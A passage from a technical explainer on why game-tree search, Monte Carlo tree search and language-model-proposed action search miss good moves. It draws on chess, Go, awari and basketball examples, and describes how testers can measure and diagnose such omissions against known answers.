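Better predictions alone don't solve the problem. If the robot knew that both people would walk straight ahead, it would still find only gaps of 0.4 metres. In practice, one of them might move 0.3 metres towards the wall as the robot approached, making the middle gap wide enough. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause, in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), attributed the problem to planners that leave out this kind of cooperation. As *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* puts the argument, even perfect predictions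 of each person's path aren't enough without a model of how people and the robot avoid each other together. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) is a later paper on such models.

This failure therefore has a different cause from parity pruning, in which Genius, according to Czub, discarded its own good moves. The robot may examine the path between the two people and still reject it, because its model leaves out how they would respond. Searching more of its own paths wouldn't help.

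In chess, leaving out a reply that would help the planner usually does no harm, because the opponent wouldn't choose it. In driving, pedestrians also want to avoid a collision, so their most likely response is often a helpful one.

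## Options that are never proposed or hardly sampled

Chess programs such as Stockfish start from the full list of legal moves and cut some of them. Monte Carlo tree search instead grows its tree one position at a time and returns most often to the moves that have scored best so far. It rules nothing out, but even in a search of millions of positions it can leave a good move with only a handful of visits or none. The problem is worse in planners that get their candidate actions from a language model, because the search can't choose an action that the model didn't generate.

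### Monte Carlo tree search in four steps

The search repeats the same four steps until its time runs out:

- **Selection:** starting at the root, the program follows one move after another until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
- **Expansion:** it adds that position to the tree.
- **Evaluation:** it estimates the result from there, either by playing random moves to the end of the game or with a static evaluation, often a neural network.
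- **Backpropagation:** it includes the estimate in the running average of every position on the path and raises each one's visit count by one.

The program then plays the first move with the highest average or, in some versions, the one with the most visits.

A formula in the selection step sets how much search each move gets. The most common version of the method, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), adds to each move's average a bonus that shrinks as the move gets more visits. *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* (Ramanujan and Selman, 2011) describes a form of UCT that tries every move in a position once before it returns to any of them.

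AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a different rule called PUCT, and so does Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on it. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, give the formula. In each position, the search follows the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average result of the move's visits so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, as seen by the side to move.
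- P is the move's prior, the probability that a neural network gives it before any search.
- N is the number of visits to all the moves in this position together.
- n is the number of visits to this move.
- c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has seldom tried. AlphaZero raises it slowly as the visits add up, but the calculations below keep it fixed.

Under PUCT, a move with a low prior may wait a long time even for its first visit.

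### How long a good move can wait

Suppose a position has two moves. The favourite has an average result of 0.5, which doesn't change. The other move is better, but the program hasn't tried it and gives it a Q of 0 until it does. Let c be 1.5, and let the favourite have all the prior that the untried move lacks. After N visits, all to the favourite, the search tries the other move if

1.5 · P · √N > 0.5 + 1.5 · (1 − P) · √N / (1 + N)

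After 370 visits, an option with a prior of 0.02 has a score of 0.5771, compared with 0.5762 for the favourite. After 369 visits, the favourite is still barely ahead.

| Prior of the untried move | Visits before the search first tries it |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 370 |
| 0.001 | about 113,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 11 million |

The favourite's own bonus soon becomes negligible, so the wait is roughly (0.5 / 1.5P)² visits. At low priors, dividing the prior by ten makes the wait about a hundred times longer. Only visits to the position where the move is available count, so a good move at ply 5 isn't tried until the position at ply 4 has had that many visits.

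The result depends heavily on the other assumptions. If the program scored an untried move as a loss, the wait at a prior of 0.02 would be about 2,600 visits. With untried moves scored as before, but the favourite's average at 0 instead of 0.5, the wait would be only 49 visits. A planner with a satisfactory move is therefore much slower to try an alternative than a planner in trouble, as with futility pruning and late move reductions.

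One visit may not be enough either. Suppose the untried move is a sacrifice that pays off only several plies later, and its first visits return −0.5. With a prior of 0.02, it gets its second visit after about 4,600 visits to the position and its third after about 10,300. If its average stays at −0.5, it gets 29 of the first million visits. Those 29 are split among the opponent's replies, so few are likely to follow the line that makes the sacrifice work.

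### Search traps

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied search traps, a kind of position that UCT misjudges badly. In a search trap, the opponent has a forced win after a bad move by the planner. The trap's level is the number of plies the win takes. At level 3, for example, the opponent moves, the planner replies and the opponent wins. They call traps up to about level 7 shallow. A minimax search finds any trap if it goes one ply deeper than the trap's level, because it also has to include the planner's bad move.

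They looked for traps in positions from 200 grandmaster chess games and 200 artificial games. Each move in the artificial games had a one-in-three chance of being random and otherwise came from the program GNU Chess. In about 12 per cent of the grandmaster positions 47 plies into the game, the player to move could step into a shallow trap. In the artificial games, the figure reached 15 per cent. They argued that such traps are very unlikely in Go, where territory across the whole board decides the result, but didn't count them there.

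UCT has trouble with traps because it averages over lines, including those in which the opponent goes wrong. Minimax scores a trap −1 as soon as it finds the opponent's winning line, whatever else the opponent could have played. Suppose the opponent has 30 moves at each turn and only one keeps the win. Random play finds the win in one line out of 30 at level 1, one in 900 at level 3 and one in 27,000 at level 5. If all the other lines are draws, the trap's average at level 5 is −0.00004.

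UCT does better than random play, because it returns more often to replies that have worked well for the opponent. Its averages eventually approach the minimax values, but it has to come across the winning line before it can favour it. Ramanujan and colleagues gave UCT as many positions to search as minimax needed to find the trap. They then compared its scores for the move into the trap and for the move it liked best, using one chess position for each level:

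| Level of the trap | UCT's best move | Move into the trap | True value of the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 | −1 |

UCT scored the losing move lower each time, but by 0.01 or less at levels 5 and 7. Ramanujan and colleagues then started the search inside the trap, so every visit went to it. UCT soon scored the level-3 trap as a loss. At levels 5 and 7, its score generally stayed above −0.15 even with ten times the effort minimax needed, although some runs at level 7 found the win. In the level-7 trap, UCT spent nearly 95 per cent of its time on positions deeper than the win it was missing.

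In the same way, averaging can make a planner miss its own win when that win depends on one exact move at each turn.

One remedy is to pass the best result up the tree instead of the average. Ramanujan and Selman tried this in the board game Mancala. Their program selected positions as UCT does but evaluated them by the difference in captured stones and passed the values up by minimax. It beat both ordinary UCT and a minimax program with alpha-beta pruning. The change helps only if a single evaluation is fairly reliable. With random playouts, averaging works better for positions with few visits.

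Ramanujan and Selman also varied UCT's exploration constant, c. At c = 0, the search tree was deep but very narrow, and at small values UCT missed too many moves and lost more games. At c = 20, it searched nearly everything to a similar depth, as minimax does, and had too little effort left for the important lines. UCT played best at about c = 2.5, where it examined some moves much less than others and still beat a full-width search of the same size. The value of c that neglects the fewest moves therefore doesn't win the most games.

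### When more sampling makes the choice worse

More visits should make an omission less likely. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) tests whether extra visits can have the opposite effect, as deeper minimax searches do in some artificial games.

They generated game trees in which every position is a win or a loss for the side to move. If that side is losing, all its moves lose. If it is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, which they call the critical rate. No move is a mistake when γ = 0, and every winning position has exactly one correct move when γ = 1.

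More search can hurt in such trees even if the program evaluates every position perfectly. In an example with γ = 1 and two moves per position, the planner is to move in a won position. The table shows the share of positions that are wins for the planner after each first move.

| Ply | After the correct move | After the wrong move | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
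| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% | 3.1 |

A search that looks only at ply 1 can't choose the wrong move. In a larger tree, most positions are deep ones, where the two moves look nearly the same. With b moves per position, each further ply divides the difference between the two moves by b. If the search spreads its visits evenly, these deep positions dominate the average and obscure the clear evidence near the root.

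Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that at γ = 1 this must happen if c is large enough. For a tree of N positions, c has to be at least

√( N³ / (2 ln N) )

At 100 positions that is about 330, far above any value a programmer would choose, so we can conclude little about practical programs from the theorem alone. Their experiments used more ordinary settings. For each combination of settings, they built 500 trees, each 50 plies deep. They simulated a realistic static evaluation by drawing scores from the distributions of Stockfish's scores for winning and losing chess positions. They divided UCT's rate of correct first moves at budgets of up to 100,000 rounds by its rate at 10 rounds, so a ratio below 1 means that the extra search made UCT choose correctly less often.

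At γ = 1, the ratio fell below 1 for every exploration constant, number of moves per position and evaluation tested. At γ = 0.9, the harm was clearest with many moves per position and a large exploration constant. At γ = 0.5, the harm almost disappeared. The same problem occurred with minimax in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above, so averaging can't be the only cause.

To see whether real games are like this, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess with 20-ply Stockfish searches. In 40 to 50 per cent of the positions they sampled, more than 90 per cent of the alternatives to the best move changed the winner. But they ignored draws and treated any score above zero as a win, so a move that took the score from +0.1 to −0.1 counted as changing the winner. Their estimates are therefore probably too high. They left open whether Monte Carlo search becomes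 pathological in any real game, and recommended that users plot its performance against the search budget before relying on it.

### Plaskett's puzzle

A Monte Carlo program misses the winning move in a chess problem from the 1970s. Gijs van Breukelen composed the problem, and the English grandmaster Jim Plaskett made it famous in 1987, when he showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels and only Mikhail Tal solved it. In a corrected version of the position, White is behind on material but can force mate in 15 moves. White checks twice with the knight, then abandons it to check with the bishop.

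Maharaj and colleagues gave this version to Stockfish 14 and Leela Chess Zero. Stockfish found the mate after searching nearly 1.9 billion positions in about 24 minutes. The mate is about 30 plies long, but Stockfish had to reach a stated depth of 37 to find it. Maharaj and colleagues attribute the delay to late move reductions, because the bishop check loses material and so probably came near the end of the move list.

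Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the mate. It evaluates far fewer positions per second than Stockfish, and the researchers estimate that, allowing for the different hardware, it had 34 times Stockfish's computing power for the task. It scored the winning first move at −5.60 pawns. In the continuation it expected, White played the first two moves of the solution and then promoted a pawn instead of giving the bishop check. Leela therefore missed the check at ply 5, and this kept its score for the first move low.

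The network gave the winning first move a prior of 7.4 per cent, against 15.8 per cent for a knight capture on e3. The capture then received 92.5 per cent of the search and the winning move 7.4 per cent. The winning move's prior was high enough for the search to try it, but the search returned to it too seldom because the early results were poor, as in the sacrifice example above.

When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. Leela's original search had already covered about 4.4 million positions after that move. If Leela searches a move in the same way whether or not it has already been played, extending the original search to a total of about 75 million positions might have been enough to find the mate.

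The published figures are not fully consistent. The knight capture isn't among the five moves listed with Leela's best scores, although PUCT normally sends most visits to the move that scores best. A single famously difficult puzzle also can't show how often Leela misses winning moves in ordinary games.

### AlphaGo's fourth game

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo won the first three games of a five-game Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It was doing well in the fourth until move 78, when Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones. Hassabis (2016) reported in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that commentators thought the move brilliant and that AlphaGo answered it with a mistake. Lee won the game.

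In this case, the opponent played the unlikely move. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's priors came from its policy network, which Google DeepMind says first learned from thousands of expert games, so the network may well have rated the move as very unlikely too. With a prior of 1 in 10,000 and the assumptions used earlier, the search would first try the move after about 11 million visits. However, Google's figure describes human players, and AlphaGo's actual prior may have been different.

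A low prior can explain why AlphaGo didn't prepare for move 78, but not why it went wrong at move 79, because the stone was already on the board and the search no longer had to propose it. According to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo's value network, its static evaluation, still put its chance of winning at about 70 per cent at move 79. The estimate didn't collapse until move 87.

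AlphaGo, playing Black, may also have had a good answer to the wedge. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum discussion that apetresc (2016) started that day, another player reported that two commentators couldn't make the wedge work against correct replies. If the commentators were right, AlphaGo missed a good reply at move 79. The public record doesn't show whether it hardly searched that reply or searched it and misjudged the result.

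AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, told reporters that it was hard to say where the holes in the program's knowledge would be, because it had improved by playing against itself. He congratulated Lee on finding one, according to beSUCCESS. A later section describes how researchers have since trained programs to look for such holes in KataGo, a stronger Go program.

### When a language model proposes the actions

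A software agent repairing a bug can't list every possible edit the way a chess program lists legal moves. In one common design, a language model proposes a few actions, and a search tries them, follows up on the promising ones and chooses the best. The number of proposals limits the search much as beam width limits a beam search.

Suppose each proposal has a probability p of being the best action, and the proposals are independent. The chance that k proposals all miss it is

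(1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 2 per cent chance of proposing an option on each independent draw, the chance that it never proposes the option in 10 draws is 0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent. The agent would need 35 draws to bring that chance below 50 per cent and 149 to bring it below 5 per cent.

PUCT eventually tries a legal move with a prior of 0.02. Here, if the model doesn't propose the best action, that action is absent from the tree, and more search among the ten proposals can't add it. Suppose the search fails to choose the best action 20 per cent of the time when the model does propose it. The agent then misses it 85 per cent of the time. A perfect search would reduce this only to 82 per cent, while ten more proposals with the same imperfect search would reduce it to 73 per cent.

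Long plans are harder because the model has to propose the right action at every step. If each proposal independently has a 20 per cent chance of being the right action, ten proposals will include it 89 per cent of the time. Over five such steps, the chance that the proposals include the right action every time falls to 57 per cent.

Proposals from one model are rarely independent in the way the formula assumes, partly because p varies between situations. Suppose the model never proposes the best action in 90 per cent of situations and proposes it with a probability of 0.2 in the rest. The average is still 0.02, but ten proposals miss the best action 91 per cent of the time. With 100 proposals, the formula gives a miss rate of 13 per cent, while the true rate is still 90 per cent. If someone can describe in advance the situations where the model never proposes the best action, those situations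 form a blind spot that no number of proposals will remove.

Proposals can also depend on each other within one situation. If the model first writes an analysis of the bug and then bases all ten edits on it, a wrong diagnosis spoils all ten. If the ten proposals are just two ideas repeated five times each, the agent has effectively made two proposals, and at p = 0.02 it misses the best action 96 per cent of the time.

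Asking for different actions can help. Suppose one popular action has a probability of 0.8 and the best action has 0.02. About eight of ten independent proposals will be the popular action. If the agent excludes that action after its first appearance and the other probabilities keep their proportions, the chance of the best action rises to 0.1 per proposal. The chance that nine further proposals all miss it is then at most 39 per cent. Asking for different actions doesn't help if the model gives the best action no probability, or if it fills the list with small variations on the same edit.

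When a tester knows the best action, the miss rate is easy to estimate from a larger sample. If m of M independent proposals in a situation contain the best action, the chance that k of them chosen at random all miss it is

C(M − m, k) / C(M, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 hits in 100 proposals and k = 10, this is 81 per cent. The tester should calculate it for each situation and then take the average. In the example with two kinds of situation, averaging p first would give 82 per cent and hide the fact that nine situations in ten are hopeless.

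## Measuring omissions against known answers

A tester who knows the best action in a position can check directly whether a planner chose it and, if not, how much worse its choice was. Nobody has solved chess or Go, so testers must get known answers from small problems that a computer can solve completely, positions composed to have one solution, or a search stronger than the one under test.

### Where the known answers come from

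An endgame tablebase gives the correct result of every chess position with a given small set of pieces. The program that builds it works backwards from all the checkmates. It marks the positions in which one side can give checkmate in one move, then those in which the other side can't avoid such a position, and so on. Any position it never marks is a draw. Tablebases now cover every endgame with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

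*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts tablebases, which guarantee the best move, with ordinary chess programs, which play strong moves in any position but without that guarantee. Tablebases cover only positions with few pieces and usually ignore castling.

Some other games have exact answers. In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) used the same backward method on awari, an African board game in which players capture stones. They worked out all 889 billion positions in 51 hours on 144 processors. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used a solver for Go endgame puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into separate areas. The solver analyses each area by itself, then works out which area to play in first.

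For bigger problems, a tester can search every action to a fixed depth. This gives the exact minimax value for that depth and static evaluation, though the true value may differ. If a pruned search to the same depth chooses a worse action, pruning must be the cause. But the comparison can't expose horizon errors, because both searches stop at the same depth.

A composed position tests one theme. For example, *Impartial Games* (2022) describes chess positions that imitate a variant of Nim and are designed to show how Leela Chess Zero handles zugzwang and waiting moves. It also describes a game against Stockfish 12 in which Leela missed a forced mate in five moves. The paper argues that an alpha-beta program would typically find such a mate almost instantly. These positions show that a weakness exists, but not how common it is, because they aren't a random sample.

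Where nothing better is available, testers can compare a planner with a deeper or wider search, by the same program or another one.

| Source of the answer | Errors it can expose | Errors it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Tablebase or complete solution | Any error that changes the result | Errors in larger problems |
| Exhaustive search to the same depth | Pruning errors | Horizon and evaluation errors |
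| Composed position | Errors on one theme | How often they occur in play |
| Deeper search by the same program | Horizon errors and temporary pruning errors | Errors that the program makes at every depth |
| Search by another program | Errors peculiar to the planner | Errors that both programs make |

An inexact reference also adds its own errors. Suppose a planner misses the best move in 10 positions out of 1,000, and the reference program chooses a worse move than the planner in 10 others. The tester sees 20 disagreements, and half of them are false alarms. Playing out both moves, or searching each one further, can show which is better in some of these positions.

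### Pruned and exhaustive search in HoopMind

*HoopMind* (Gong, Guo and Ding, 2026) compares a pruned search with an exhaustive one in a program that recommends actions to the attacking side in basketball. In each state, the player with the ball can shoot, drive in one of three directions or pass to one of four teammates. The program looks two actions ahead and ends every sequence with a shot, which it values in expected points. A model built from past games supplies the defence's response, so the search branches only on the attack's actions. The exhaustive search evaluates 57 shots: one immediately, 7 after one action and 49 after two.

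To save time, the program ranks the drives and passes by a quick, optimistic estimate of their value and keeps at most k of them. It also stops going down the list once an estimate is at least a margin ε below the best value found so far. Gong and colleagues say openly that the estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit, which makes this forward pruning. They measured the cost on 300 random states:

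| Candidates kept (k) | Margin (ε) | Search saved | Same first action as exhaustive search | Average loss in expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 65.8% | 85.0% | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 55.0% | 91.3% | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 43.4% | 97.0% | 0.001 |

The program uses the last setting, which disagreed with the exhaustive search in nine states. If the average loss covers all 300 states, the loss per disagreement was only about 0.03 points, compared with about 0.15 at k = 4.

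The test can't detect omitted plans longer than two actions. Suppose the best two-action plan is worth 1.10 points, and three passes would reach an open shooter worth 1.30. The program gives each pass a 3.5 per cent chance of failing, so the three-pass plan is worth 0.965³ × 1.30, or about 1.17. Both searches would miss this better plan, and their agreement would count as a success. Gong and colleagues report that searching deeper didn't change the chosen action, but they give no figures for this.

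The nine disagreements could also have something in common. The quick estimate for a pass assumes the receiver will take a nearly open shot. It may therefore underrate a pass to a poor shooter who can then pass to a better one, much as chess programs underrate quiet preparation. The published results don't break the disagreements down by type of action, so we can't tell whether they form a blind spot.

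### Miss rate and average cost

If a tester checks n positions and the planner chooses a worse action than the best one in m of them, then

miss rate = m / n

average cost per decision = (1/n) · Σ [V(a\*) − V(a)]

where V(a\*) − V(a) is the loss in each position, as defined at the start. Dividing the total loss by m instead of n gives the average cost per miss. Positions in which every action is equally good don't belong in n, because the planner can't go wrong there and they would make the miss rate look smaller.

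The awari solution shows why a tester needs both numbers. Romein and Bal checked the games between Marvin and Softwari, the two programs that competed at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. People had expected both programs to play almost perfectly.

| Program | Miss rate | Average cost per move | Average cost per miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin | 18% | 0.27 stones | 1.5 stones |
| Softwari | 13% | 0.25 stones | 1.9 stones |

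Softwari made fewer mistakes, but its mistakes were more expensive. The figures in the last column follow from the other two.

Chess tablebases use a coarser scale. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, counted a move by Leela as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested Leela on the nontrivial positions in nine endgames with three or four pieces. The table shows four of these endgames, first with the strong network choosing a move by itself and then after 400 rounds of Monte Carlo search.

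| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

Across all six four-piece endgames, the search made 714 mistakes in 20.6 million positions, or about one in 29,000. This average doesn't show that the rate was about 30 times higher with a pawn on each side than with a pawn against a queen.

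Some of these mistakes may be misjudgements rather than omissions. A tester can check by searching longer with the same evaluation. In one position, Leela chose a king move that only drew, and switched to a winning move after about 12,000 rounds of search, so its mistake at the usual limit of 1,600 rounds was an omission. Husna and Müller found a Go puzzle with a single winning move that KataGo didn't choose even after more than 200,000 visits, which looks more like a misjudgement.

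More search doesn't always give a better answer. On the hardest Go puzzles, KataGo's success rate with its strong network rose at first and then fell as the search budget grew from 100 to 102,400 visits. In one puzzle, it found a winning move and later abandoned it for a losing one. A tester should therefore try several budgets and report the results for all of them.

### Breaking the miss rate down

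An overall miss rate can hide a selective blind spot. A planner that misses 3 per cent of every kind of move has the same overall rate as one that misses 1 per cent of 900 captures and checks and 21 per cent of 100 quiet moves, which is 30 misses in 1,000 positions. Only the second has a blind spot that a tester could describe in advance. The useful ways to break down the miss rate are by the depth at which an action's value becomes apparent, by who takes the action, and by the kind of action.

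Tablebases can give the number of plies to mate, and Haque and colleagues used this measure of depth to sort the queen-versus-rook positions. With 400 rounds of search, Leela made mistakes only when the mate was far away, but beyond that point the error rate didn't rise steadily with distance. Without search, the network also tended to make more mistakes at depths with few positions, perhaps because it had seldom seen such positions in training. A high miss rate at a great depth can therefore reflect the rarity of the positions as well as the distance to mate.

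Comparing accuracy in won and drawn positions is a rough way to test whether a planner misses its own opportunities more often than its opponent's. A mistake in a won position wastes the planner's chance to win, while one in a drawn position lets the opponent win. Haque and colleagues found that Leela was more accurate in drawn positions in many endgames, which is consistent with a planner that detects threats better than opportunities. This is weak evidence, however, because won and drawn positions differ in many other ways.

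When misses are sorted by type, it's easy to confuse the miss rate for one type with that type's share of all misses. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) examined won endgames in which the weaker side had a single pawn left. They measured how often the pawn was under attack when a program's network, without search, chose a wrong move. With a queen and rook against the pawn, it was under attack in 87 per cent of Stockfish's mistakes. They also called the 49 per cent share with a queen and bishop very high, but the pawn was under attack in 53 per cent of the positions that Stockfish handled correctly with those pieces. The table converts their published shares into miss rates.

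| Stronger side's pieces | Share of mistakes with the pawn attacked | Miss rate, pawn attacked | Miss rate, pawn safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen and rook | 87% | 0.39% | 0.08% |
| Queen and bishop | 49% | 0.37% | 0.43% |
| Rook | 10% | 1.24% | 4.48% |

Attacked pawns were a real weakness only with a queen and rook, where an attack on the pawn made mistakes about five times as likely. With a rook alone, mistakes were much more common when the pawn was safe.

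Average error size needs similar care. When Sadmine and colleagues measured how far Leela's wrong moves fell short in four-piece endgames, the average was about 4 pawns, but the standard deviation was about 17. A few very large errors can dominate such an average, so the median or the full distribution is more informative.

### What a win rate hides

Most programmers judge a change by playing matches. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which a new program plays Stockfish twice from each opening, once with each colour, and is rated on its score. Matches are a good way to tell whether a program has become stronger overall, but they can hide a rare blind spot, as with Stockfish's missed mates.

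Suppose a blind spot makes a planner drop half a point in one game out of 200, which lowers its average score by a quarter of a percentage point. If half of all games are draws and the planner wins and loses equally often, a tester needs about 77,000 games to bring the 95 per cent margin of error down to that size. Even then, the score wouldn't show which positions were responsible. A tester who knew which class of positions was affected could find the problem in an afternoon with 200 positions from that class.

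Winning can also hide mistakes because the opponent makes them too. Marvin won the deciding game of the awari tournament despite 13 wrong moves. KataGo won every match against the exact solver when they started from one group of Go endgames, although the group included a position that KataGo had failed to solve at any budget. That position didn't affect the matches because the side to move was losing anyway.

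### A paired test for asymmetry

A tester can find out whether a planner overlooks its own moves more than the opponent's by showing it the same move in both roles. Czub did this with one position in his demonstration with Genius. A proper test needs many positions, each with one clearly best move, so that two equally good moves can't produce a false disagreement.

For each position P, the tester does the following:

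1. Give the planner P with the best move available to it, search d plies, and record whether it chooses the move.
2. Clear all stored results.
3. Go back one ply, so that the planner has the other side and can move into P. Allow only that first move, search d + 1 plies, and record whether the planner predicts the best move as the opponent's reply.

The extra ply leaves the planner d plies after it moves into P, so both searches end in the same positions. Restricting the first move keeps the planner from avoiding P, and keeps the scores of other first moves from changing what it prunes after P. Under these conditions, a planner that treats both sides alike should find the move in both searches or in neither, unless it has special rules for the root.

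Suppose a tester tries 200 pairs and gets these invented results:

| | Found as the opponent's reply | Missed as the opponent's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Found as the planner's move | 150 | 6 |
| Missed as the planner's move | 24 | 20 |

The planner misses 22 per cent of the moves when they are its own and 13 per cent when they are the opponent's. The 170 pairs with the same result in both roles tell us nothing about asymmetry. If the planner had no bias, each of the other 30 would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6:

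p = 2 · [C(30, 0) + C(30, 1) + … + C(30, 6)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.0014

The estimated difference in miss rates is 9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of about 5 points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. Two hundred positions taken from the same ten games, or made by slightly varying one combination, carry much less information than two hundred unrelated positions.

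The root can also distort the result. Stockfish, for example, exempts root moves from some of its pruning. A planner with such exemptions might find its own move at ply 1 but miss the same kind of move at ply 3, so the test would underestimate the asymmetry. One remedy is to start the planner's version two plies earlier, in a position where the opponent has only one legal reply, and search d + 2 plies, so that the planner's move comes at ply 3.

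Like Czub's test, this one can't show whether pruning, extensions or evaluation is responsible.

### What zero misses can prove

Suppose the planner passes every test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system misses nothing in n test positions, the 95 per cent upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n when that limit is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A perfect score on 300 positions is still consistent with a miss rate of about 1 per cent, and a tester who wants to rule out a rate of one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 positions with no misses.

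The rule applies separately to each class of position. If only 10 of the 300 positions depend on a quiet move, and the planner misses none of them, its miss rate for quiet moves could still be as high as 26 per cent. (The approximation gives 30 per cent because it is less accurate for small n.) A large general test set can therefore provide almost no evidence about a particular blind spot.

The positions must also resemble those the planner will face. HoopMind's 300 random states may contain few of the situations that matter most in a real game. Testing every relevant position removes sampling error. Haque and colleagues did this for rook against rook and found no mistakes, so the mistake rate for that network and search budget was zero, though it could differ with other settings.

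### Finding the cause of a miss

A tester who has found a miss can locate its cause by changing one thing at a time and repeating the search. The easiest change is to force the missed move at the root, so that the planner has to examine it.

*Zugwise* (2026), a paper on a system for reading handwritten chess score sheets, contains a useful protocol for measuring omissions. It compares a search that can choose any move with one restricted to a list of candidates. Both use one thread, a fresh game and the same budget of positions, so stored results and random timing can't explain a difference. But the restricted search spends its whole budget on fewer moves, so a candidate may score better only because it was searched more, as when Maharaj and colleagues played the first move of Plaskett's puzzle for Leela.

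The earlier bishop example shows how several changes work together. In that example, late move reductions take two plies from each of the planner's two quiet moves. Suppose the planner searches a forced root move to full depth.

| Search | Score of the quiet first move |
|---|---|
| Five plies, normal | 0 |
| Five plies, first move forced | 0 |
| Seven plies, normal | 0 |
| Seven plies, first move forced | +3 |
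| Five plies, reductions switched off | +3 |

Forcing the move doesn't help at five plies because the search still reduces the depth of the second quiet move. Searching two plies deeper doesn't help by itself either. Switching off the reductions corrects the score at the original depth, which identifies them as the cause. Without this last test, a tester might blame the evaluation.

Searching one ply deeper and then two also helps to detect a parity effect. If the planner finds the move with one extra ply but not with two, its choice may depend on which side moves last. If it finds the move with both, the original search was probably too shallow, possibly because a reduction had shortened it.

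Switching off rules one at a time can fail to identify the cause of an omission when two rules skip the same move. If futility pruning and a limit on quiet moves would each skip a move, the planner still misses it when only one of them is off. The tester should therefore also start with every rule off and switch them on one by one.

When Gong and colleagues increased HoopMind's candidates from four to five, they also reduced the margin from 0.05 to 0.02, which makes the program stop earlier. The rise in agreement from 85.0 to 91.3 per cent therefore reflects both changes. From five candidates to six, only the list changed, so the further gain of 17 states, to 97.0 per cent, comes from widening it. Keeping all seven drives and passes would show how many of the remaining nine disagreements come from the margin.

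In Monte Carlo search, the tester can compare priors with early value estimates. In one endgame, Leela's network gave the winning pawn move a slightly higher prior than a drawing king move, but a lower initial value. Leela chose the king move until it had searched about 2,700 rounds. The misleading initial value can explain this miss, but a low prior can't.

The direction of a scoring error is another clue to whose moves were pruned, since pruning only the planner's moves can't raise a score and pruning only the opponent's can't lower it. A tester can find the direction by comparing a pruned search with an unpruned one at the same depth. Lim and Lee (2006), in *Properties of Forward Pruning in Game-Tree Search*, simulated a million random trees for each setting they tried. The planner very rarely chose one of the two worst of its five first moves when its own moves were pruned, but it did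 so more often when the opponent's were. When a program prunes both sides, as most do, the two errors can cancel and the score may look right.

The following table summarises the likely causes.

| Change | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Force the move at the same depth | It now scores best | The search neglected it at the root |
| Force the move at the same depth | It still scores badly | Depth, pruning further down or evaluation |
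| Add one ply, then two | Found with both | Horizon or a depth reduction |
| Add one ply, then two | Found with one, lost with two | Parity effect |
| Switch off one pruning rule | Found at the same depth | That rule, perhaps together with others |
| Switch off all pruning | Still missed at the same depth | Horizon or evaluation |
| Widen the candidate list | Found | The planner never proposed the move |
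| Make all these changes | Still missed | Evaluation, or a wrong reference answer |

Some causes remain hard to separate. Searching one ply deeper can find a move hidden by either the horizon or a reduction, so the tester has to repeat the test without pruning to tell them apart. Futility and null-move pruning both use static scores, so a faulty evaluation can cause a pruning error. Either replacing the evaluation or switching off the pruning rule would then recover the move.

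The search budget creates a similar problem. If the time limit is fixed, switching off a rule makes the search shallower, and the planner may miss the move for a new reason. Fixing the depth instead lets the planner examine many more positions than it could in a real game. Running the test both ways shows whether the rule hides the move and whether removing it would help in practice.

If the paired test shows an asymmetry, the tester can repeat it with the program's evaluation replaced by a plain material count, which scores both sides alike. If the asymmetry remains, pruning or extensions must be contributing to it. If it disappears, the evaluation was probably involved, but it may have acted by changing what the program pruned. A tester without access to the program's code usually can't make this substitution and has to rely on forcing moves and varying the search depth.

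## Testing chess engines with equivalent positions

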